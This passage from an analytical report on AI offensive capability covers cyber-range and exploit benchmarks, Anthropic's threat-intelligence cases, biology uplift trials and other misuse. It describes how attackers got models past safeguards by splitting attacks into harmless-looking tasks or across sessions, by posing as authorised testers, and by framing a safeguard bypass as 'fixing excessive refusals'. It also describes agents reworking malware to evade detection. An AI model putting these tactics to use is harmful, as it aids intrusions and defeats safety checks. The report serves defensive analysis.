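| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

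Besides running well-known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, AISI said it had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. Models had less reason to work this way in those ranges because they contained a planted way through, but GPT-5.6 Sol had as much reason as these models to do so in Zero Energy and failed.

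GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level its true success rate could be as low as about 74 per cent. All twelve runs took place on one hardened network, Zero Energy. They show that the model can defeat that network reliably, but give much less information about how many others it could defeat.

#### The conditions of the test

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not have expected the same help from them. Removing safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, but not how much danger a particular release adds.

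Each computer's automatic protection was running while the models attacked the network, but no security team or AI system was there to investigate warnings. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates passwords and other secrets from the rest of the system, because it worked badly on simulated machines. This may have helped the models, because their goal was a stored secret. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

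A misconfigured router let models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside unaided. The error doesn't explain why the newer models beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the same range. It is also fairly realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers too, and specialists left this opening despite spending five months securing the network.

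Other differences from a real company could help either side. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old servers, both of which help attackers. It also ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and watch for intruders. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the model could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

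The NCSC treated the result as important despite these limits. In the summary of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it says that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That seems a fair reading, since one OpenAI model failed every attempt at the test and the next succeeded every time.

### Tests on real software

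A simulated network contains only what its builders put there, even when they try not to leave a way through. The testing company Irregular therefore built a benchmark from real phones, routers, databases and other products. Each challenge, as described in *FrontierCyber*, specifies the system, the attacker's starting position and the goal, but not how to reach it. One goal might be to copy a file from a phone using an app that has no permission to read it. The evaluators don't plant a vulnerability, but they hide a flag that the model can reach only by achieving the goal.

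Evaluators also record partial progress. For instance, they install an app with a unique name on a phone and have the model attack the phone through its web browser. The browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never completes the challenge.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be.

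| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and outside the elite band, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the easy ones. Nobody knows the route to a solution in advance, so Irregular has to estimate difficulty from factors such as the programming language and how closely others have examined the code. These estimates evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, at least below the elite level. The overall increase from 34 to 86 is therefore better evidence than the score in any one band.

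GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during testing. One affected the latest available version of a widely used database system and let an attacker with access to the server run commands on it. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages, though Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for that challenge.

Challenges built on real products may also become harder when the maker fixes a flaw, or easier when someone publishes one. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same frozen version of the benchmark and at the same time. This makes the comparison between the two OpenAI models fair, but it rules out a long trend line like the one AISI draws from its short tasks.

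#### A perfect score and a lower one

Tests built on published vulnerabilities are easier to repeat, but a model may have read the answers in training. ExploitBench measures how well models turn known vulnerabilities into exploits, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that exposure to the answers in training had helped, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model scored 39.0 per cent on this version and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the Italian technology website noze.

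The drop from 100 to 39 does not directly measure memorisation, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and 20 flaws from one program are a small sample. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set while writing far fewer tokens, so remembering old answers cannot explain all of the improvement between models. During the test, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI ran the model with the access it offers for defensive security work, which ordinary users do not have.

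Findings on how far this ability goes differ, but they can all be true because the tests involved different targets and different amounts of expert attention. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In an assessment led by human experts, OpenAI saw the model break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI counted this towards its judgement that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The model also defeated Zero Energy, another hardened target, eleven times.

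### What the scores mean for a defended organisation

For an organisation with a security team, the biggest gap in these tests is that they include no defenders. The longer an intrusion takes, the more chances defenders have to notice it. Suppose a security team has a 5 per cent chance each hour (an invented figure) of detecting and removing the attacker. At its median time of 42.6 hours in Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra would finish before being removed about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would do so about 45 per cent of the time at its median of 15.4 hours, and about 76 per cent of the time in a run as fast as its best. The two models look equally good in a test without defenders, but the faster one would be far more dangerous to an organisation with such a team.

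A better defending team matters just as much. If defenders had a 20 per cent chance of removing GPT-6.2 Astra in each hour, it would last the 15.4 hours only about 3 per cent of the time. This calculation is crude, because a model's activity may be much easier to spot in some hours than in others, and an attacker could do part of the research beforehand on a private copy of the same software. A model with evidence that defenders were present might also work more slowly to avoid them.

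There is some evidence that stealth has improved less than other skills. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it evaded detection in only 52 per cent of attempts, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set has just 22 tasks, so this evidence is weak. On CyScenarioBench, whose simulated networks include monitoring, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for its predecessor, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. The model can evidently succeed despite monitoring, although simulated staff may be easier to get past than real ones.

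Short tasks can show which skills an attacker could now get from an AI model, but they leave out the target organisation's network. FrontierCyber comes closer to measuring an organisation's risk in one respect, because an exploit for the current version of a popular database could work against any organisation that runs that version where an attacker can reach it, whatever the rest of its network looks like. The benchmark does not test what the attacker could do next, which would depend on what else the organisation had placed around the database.

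Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that solves a range has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but one that fails might have done better with a larger budget or a better scaffold. AISI saw no plateau in performance on The Last Ones, even at 100 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's failure to solve any elite challenge is therefore reassuring about the model as Irregular ran it in 2026, but much less so about the same model with a larger budget.

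Most organisations are not well defended, so the easier tests are more relevant to them. In November 2026, the NCSC observed that attackers using AI agents were not exploiting new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The dental practice, with its unexamined booking software and nobody watching the network at night, is much more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy, and models have been able to complete The Last Ones since April.

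## What attackers have done with coding agents

In early 2025, attackers who used language models mostly wanted advice. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalls that people were copying text in and out of a chatbot to build malware and deceptive emails. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, attackers used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group was using the agent to carry out most of an intrusion.

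Much of the public record of this change comes from Anthropic, which looks for accounts that misuse its models, closes them and publishes some of what it finds.

### Extortion with one operator

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal who used Claude Code in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole records and threatened to publish them, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware does.

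Claude helped break into the networks and choose which data to take. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much they might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal had told Claude that this was authorised security testing and had given it a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions.

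### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

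A human operator entered a target. The group's software then split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to copies of Claude. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator contributed about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time in that stage.

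These percentages don't include the work of building the scaffold. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part. He also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude. The operators also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery.

Several security specialists objected to how little Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, noted that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head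 of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had intervened.

Others questioned motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice them, and suspected they wanted to be seen.

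None of this disproves the intrusions, and Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But the 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on records that only Anthropic holds. It is best read as a claim that the model did most of the routine work once skilled people had built a system for it.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Two dramatic cases are weak evidence of what most attackers do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify, so they are not a random sample even of banned accounts.

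For each account they wrote a summary of the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. This produced 13,873 observations. Most accounts used Claude for preparation:

| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
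| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with no known victim could still score highly. The score therefore reflects how much attention a case deserves rather than the damage it did.

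Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. But the requests also changed, with those to develop tools falling by 12 per cent and those to find accounts inside a victim's network rising by 8.9 per cent. The typical account used 16 techniques in each half, so attackers were not simply asking for more kinds of help.

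Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When the researchers removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in that remaining score. The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak guide. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

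The researchers argue that GTG-1002 stood out for its orchestration, the use of a scaffold that lets a model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. This fits the earlier finding that attacks with many steps depend on continuing after a failure. But the ATT&CK catalogue has no category for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts. Their claim rests largely on GTG-1002 itself, and the only other evidence is indirect. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that difference may arise because the score already includes how much the model contributed.

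The result about skill is firmer, though it applies only to people Anthropic caught. Skilled attackers are presumably better at avoiding detection, so skill may matter more among those who got away. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some of the same results, but they come from Anthropic's data, so the report is not a second source for them.

### Five operations from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's approach in every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance and biological misuse. It adds that anyone can now download scaffolds that do much of what GTG-1002's did. Attackers can therefore skip most of the step that Klein called the hardest.

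| Actor | Scale | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage group (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Chose each target and revised the agents' instructions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective (GTG-50014) | Data taken from about 200 organisations through one software provider and thousands through another | Set general goals and handled the extortion |
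| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations targeted | Built the workflows, used the results and took part in intrusions |
| Russian-speaking criminal actor (GTG-50020) | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Set the scope of each attack |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Chose targets and gave the agents tasks |

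#### The espionage group

Anthropic says its evidence on the Russian-linked group is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. From a North African government authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. It also broke into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

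Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and reworked it until the products no longer did. Until now, each new detection had forced attackers to spend time and money replacing their tools. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", AI shifts this burden back to defenders, since attackers may now be able to replace a tool faster than defenders can learn to detect it.

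#### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters was known for large thefts and extortion before these cases, and the clearest effect of AI was to make its attacks faster. In one breach, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says agents did nearly all of the work.

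The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic says that very often the person in charge may not have understood the victim's systems and left the details to the model.

#### The exploit workshop

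The group with the two undergraduates used agents to look for flaws around the clock, even when its members were away. One workflow, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several other unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them on its own copies of the product. It took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

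One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case is therefore better evidence that AI multiplies the output of people with some training than that it lets complete novices find zero-days.

#### The criminal actor and the hacktivist

The Russian-speaking criminal actor had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data. It then targeted AI companies and stole the keys that give their software access to models.

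The hacktivist, who also used stolen keys, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks. They took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. Working alone, they then built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data and published it, so that anyone could search by name for people associated with a political movement. Anthropic calls the case one of its clearest examples of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy.

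#### Familiar methods and less labour

Most of the weaknesses exploited in the five operations were familiar ones, such as stolen passwords and devices without the latest updates. The undergraduates' group and the hacktivist did find new flaws, but none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, describes the main change as AI taking over work that used to set state-backed teams apart.

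More autonomy did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Autonomy lets an attacker handle more victims with less effort, but the harm to each victim depends on what the attacker takes and how they use it. The dental practice's patient records would be just as sensitive if a person had spent a week stealing them by hand. With an agent, though, an attack takes so little effort that a small practice may now be worth targeting.

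### What other companies have seen

OpenAI's reports in 2025 were more reassuring. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain novel offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. One case involved accounts that appeared to serve Chinese intelligence and whose operators were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. According to OpenAI, they used ChatGPT for help with deceptive emails and scripts, which is much closer to advice than to an autonomous attack.

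This is consistent with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, which also relied on standard tools. The companies disagree more about emphasis than facts. OpenAI concluded from the familiar techniques that little had changed, while Anthropic saw a major change because an attacker needed far fewer people to use them. OpenAI's later report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), doesn't settle the disagreement because it covers only propaganda campaigns.

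Google's evidence is more useful as a check because some of it comes from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates breaches for victims. An investigator who starts from a breach can find AI use that the model's developer missed. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described attackers using malware that could change its behavior with AI while it ran.

In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented this. Google did not think the attackers had used its own model, Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.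 The same report says that attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting.

By September, Google was describing a larger role for agents. CyberInsider reports that one financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers' operations have benefited from AI, though this is an expert's working assumption and not a count. In November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promotes its security products.

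Microsoft's July 2026 report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks partly supports one of Anthropic's cases. It came out two months before Anthropic attributed the attacks to the Russian-linked group. Anthropic cites the report for how the attackers stole data and delivered malware, but Anthropic is the only source for what Claude contributed.

Together, the reports give good reason to believe that agents now carry out substantial parts of real intrusions. Anthropic and Google found this separately, and some of Google's evidence comes from breaches involving other developers' models. The share of the work that the models do is much less certain.

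### Estimating uplift from incidents

Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but an investigator can observe only what an attacker did with AI, not what they would have done without it. Suppose a criminal uses an agent to breach 17 dental practices in a month. Anthropic's records could look much the same whether the agent added two breaches, because the criminal would have managed 15 with ordinary tools, or all 17, because they would have given up before the first.

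AISI's experiment on virus protocols avoided this problem by giving some participants only the internet. Nobody can run such a trial on real criminals, so investigators rely on weaker evidence, such as expert estimates of the labour saved. Even if Klein's estimate of a team of ten is right, it does not show that the attack depended on AI, because a government could probably have hired ten people. A lone hacktivist might be unable to attack without the same saving.

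Signs that attackers lack the skills to do the work themselves also make it more plausible that they needed the model. Anthropic's August 2025 report says that North Korean workers who had fraudulently obtained remote programming jobs seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. Still, another model or a skilled friend might have given them the same help.

#### Which cases become public

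The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. If a thousand attackers tried coding agents and only five achieved anything new, an accurate report on those five could still mislead readers about the average attacker.

Other attackers never appear in these reports. Some use stolen keys, so their activity looks like the key owner's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, in which case each developer sees only part of an operation. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year attackers would run models on their own computers, where no company could watch them. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic's cases show that many attackers were still using a company's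 model in 2026, but OpenAI says that China's covert online operations emphasise locally run open-weight models.

The published cases therefore probably overstate what a typical attacker gets from AI and understate how many attackers use it. Without knowing how large either error is, nobody can use these cases to estimate the total harm that AI has added.

News coverage sometimes counts targets as victims. CyberScoop's article on GTG-1002 says the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian-linked campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that may have appeared only in the group's plans.

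Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these reports. It was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September report, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story on WDBO. In such a report, a company advertises its model's power and its own vigilance, but it also admits that its product helped spies and extortionists, which is bad publicity. The September report includes technical indicators that other defenders can check, which answers part of Beaumont's criticism of the earlier one.

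Better evidence would come from sampling breaches rather than accounts. Investigators could choose the breaches without knowing whether AI was involved, look for signs of it, and then compare the speed and damage of attacks with and without those signs. The two groups would still differ in other ways, since more ambitious attackers may adopt AI sooner, but the sample would include attackers whom no AI company had noticed.

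### The gap between tests and attacks

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. All the attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Yet the most striking test results, including Mythos Preview's 181 browser exploits, came from the models that Anthropic did not find attackers using.

The absence of known attacks does not show that the stronger models are harmless. Anthropic limited access to Mythos and put safeguards on both families, which may have prevented attacks. Some misuse may also have gone undetected, and the record stops in August, before Anthropic released its latest Mythos model.

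Attackers may also have had little need for stronger models. In many of these operations stolen logins were enough, so the attackers did not need a model that could write a browser exploit. The agents mainly tried each login, made sense of unfamiliar systems and sorted the stolen data, which models well below the frontier could do.

Tests and incidents therefore reveal different dangers. A policy that treated a model as dangerous only once it could defeat a hardened target would have missed the models used in the ShinyHunters thefts. But a policy based only on past incidents would react too late to a model that makes new kinds of attack practical, because those attacks would happen after its release.

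At least one attacker thinks that stronger models are worth the effort of getting access to them. The actor who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none of them worked.

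## Dangerous uses beyond hacking

Hacking suits a coding agent because nearly all the work happens on a computer. In other fields, an agent can do only part of the job. A rocket maker still has to build and fire the rocket, and a propagandist still has to persuade someone. The danger added by better coding skills depends largely on how much work remains after the agent's part is finished.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

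Biologists do much of their work on computers. An agent can search the literature, look up genetic sequences in public databases, analyse results and run software for designing molecules. Much of this is ordinary programming. But an agent cannot supply biological material, equipment or the practice needed to keep cells healthy for weeks.

AISI put more than 280 open-ended written biology questions to people with doctorates, who scored 38 per cent. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored roughly 61 per cent. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models roughly 83 per cent. By mid-2025 models also beat experts at diagnosing problems from pictures, which matters because a beginner often can't describe what went wrong.

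Models did less well at producing a whole design. They could find the needed genetic sequences from a general description, but they struggled to assemble them and sometimes put them in the wrong order. These results cover models released up to October 2025.

#### Two trials, two answers

AISI found that models greatly improved novices' odds of writing a workable protocol, but that finding concerned only work on paper. Two larger trials, both using models from 2025, show that how much models help novices depends heavily on whether the task goes beyond paper.

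*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, with up to 13 hours allowed, under one of the two conditions. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

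Four of the eight sets of tasks had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. However, the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so many participants were not using the models as effectively as they could have. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

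*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of the same question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a group that could use leading models without their safety classifiers or to a group that had only the internet. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

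Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

Partial progress gives a better idea of what the models contributed. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62), a modest and uncertain gain.

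Laboratory skill may be hard for a chatbot to teach, but it doesn't explain all of the failures. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. In the task with the most computer analysis, however, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may have corrected many of those mistakes, so the result is a weak guide to what novices could do with the models of December 2026.

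Neither trial tested people with much laboratory experience, although half of the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological sciences. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed the benefit only for the task of growing cells, and found no clear sign that it did.

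#### Scientists with hidden identities

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve highly trained working scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic was worried about research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, together with efforts to hide who was doing it. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so it isn't clear that any of the five cases counts as misuse if misuse means deliberate harm.

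In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed work at a military research institute to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the job as fixing excessive refusals. Claude's coding skill thus helped biological research indirectly, by helping the operator get around a safeguard on biology.

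In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges the help was mostly clerical. In the third, a customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a family of dangerous viruses, including the hypothesis and statistical plan, in about an hour. The classifiers did not stop it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

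The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to generate improved versions. The stated purpose was to develop medicines, but the same software could generate harmful compounds. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

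Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats aided by Claude. But it also says it can no longer give the assurance, as it did for its 2025 models, that its models are well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research.

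### Cryptography

Finding a new attack on a code can be purely digital work, since the attack can begin as mathematics. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A computer checked the proofs.

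The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Such a result can be important without being usable. Suppose, as in a textbook example that is not Anthropic's formula, that the number of steps is *n* raised to the power of log₂ *n*. A problem of size 1,024 then takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ needed if each extra unit of size doubled the work. But a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

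The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the current US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

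A second set of findings may matter sooner than those in the lattice papers. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency says these unpublished findings concern cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods that week, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency wanted the research paused, but the companies did not announce a pause.

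The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her objection has merit, since keeping a finding secret does not stop another laboratory from rediscovering it with its own model, and it leaves the people who need to replace the affected systems with less information.

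### Weapons, surveillance, propaganda and fraud

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows models doing work that people used to do in these four fields. The kind of work and what it achieved differ by field.

A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles used Claude Code in place of software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude made it easier to write and simulate the software that steers a rocket, but the group still had to build the rocket. When it fired one, the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group had split its work across sessions to hide the purpose and had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

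In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the user had the warrant requirement removed from that function. Claude did work that would otherwise have required a team of programmers, though only a government could provide access to the networks. Anthropic closed the account, but the system remained in use because it runs on local computers with other models.

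In Bangladesh, one person automated a covert campaign in support of a political party, though Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. A program repeatedly prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The campaign produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, aimed mainly at rural supporters with limited literacy. Writing the material took almost no effort, but Anthropic found no evidence that it spread beyond the accounts that posted it.

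The fraud case reached many more people. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as having human users, but about three quarters of the profiles were Claude under false names. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. It sped up the conversations, which had been the slow part of the scheme, while the studio paid real people to make the video calls that persuaded doubtful customers. The fraud was hard to detect from any single chat, where Claude seemed to be playing an ordinary companion role.

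### Why hacking came first

These fields differ in how much of the harmful work an agent can do, how soon feedback shows whether an attempt has worked, and how quickly defenders can react. The entries below are rough judgements based on the cases and general knowledge of each field.

| Field | Digital share of the work | Time to see whether it worked | Time for defenders to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
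| Hacking | Nearly all | Seconds to hours | Days to months |
| Cryptography | All of the discovery | Short, if a computer can check the proof | Years, to replace a standard everywhere |
| Biology | Planning, analysis and design | Days to weeks per experiment | Weeks for tests, often much longer for vaccines |
| Weapons software | The software, but not the weapon | Short in simulation, long in the field | Months to years |
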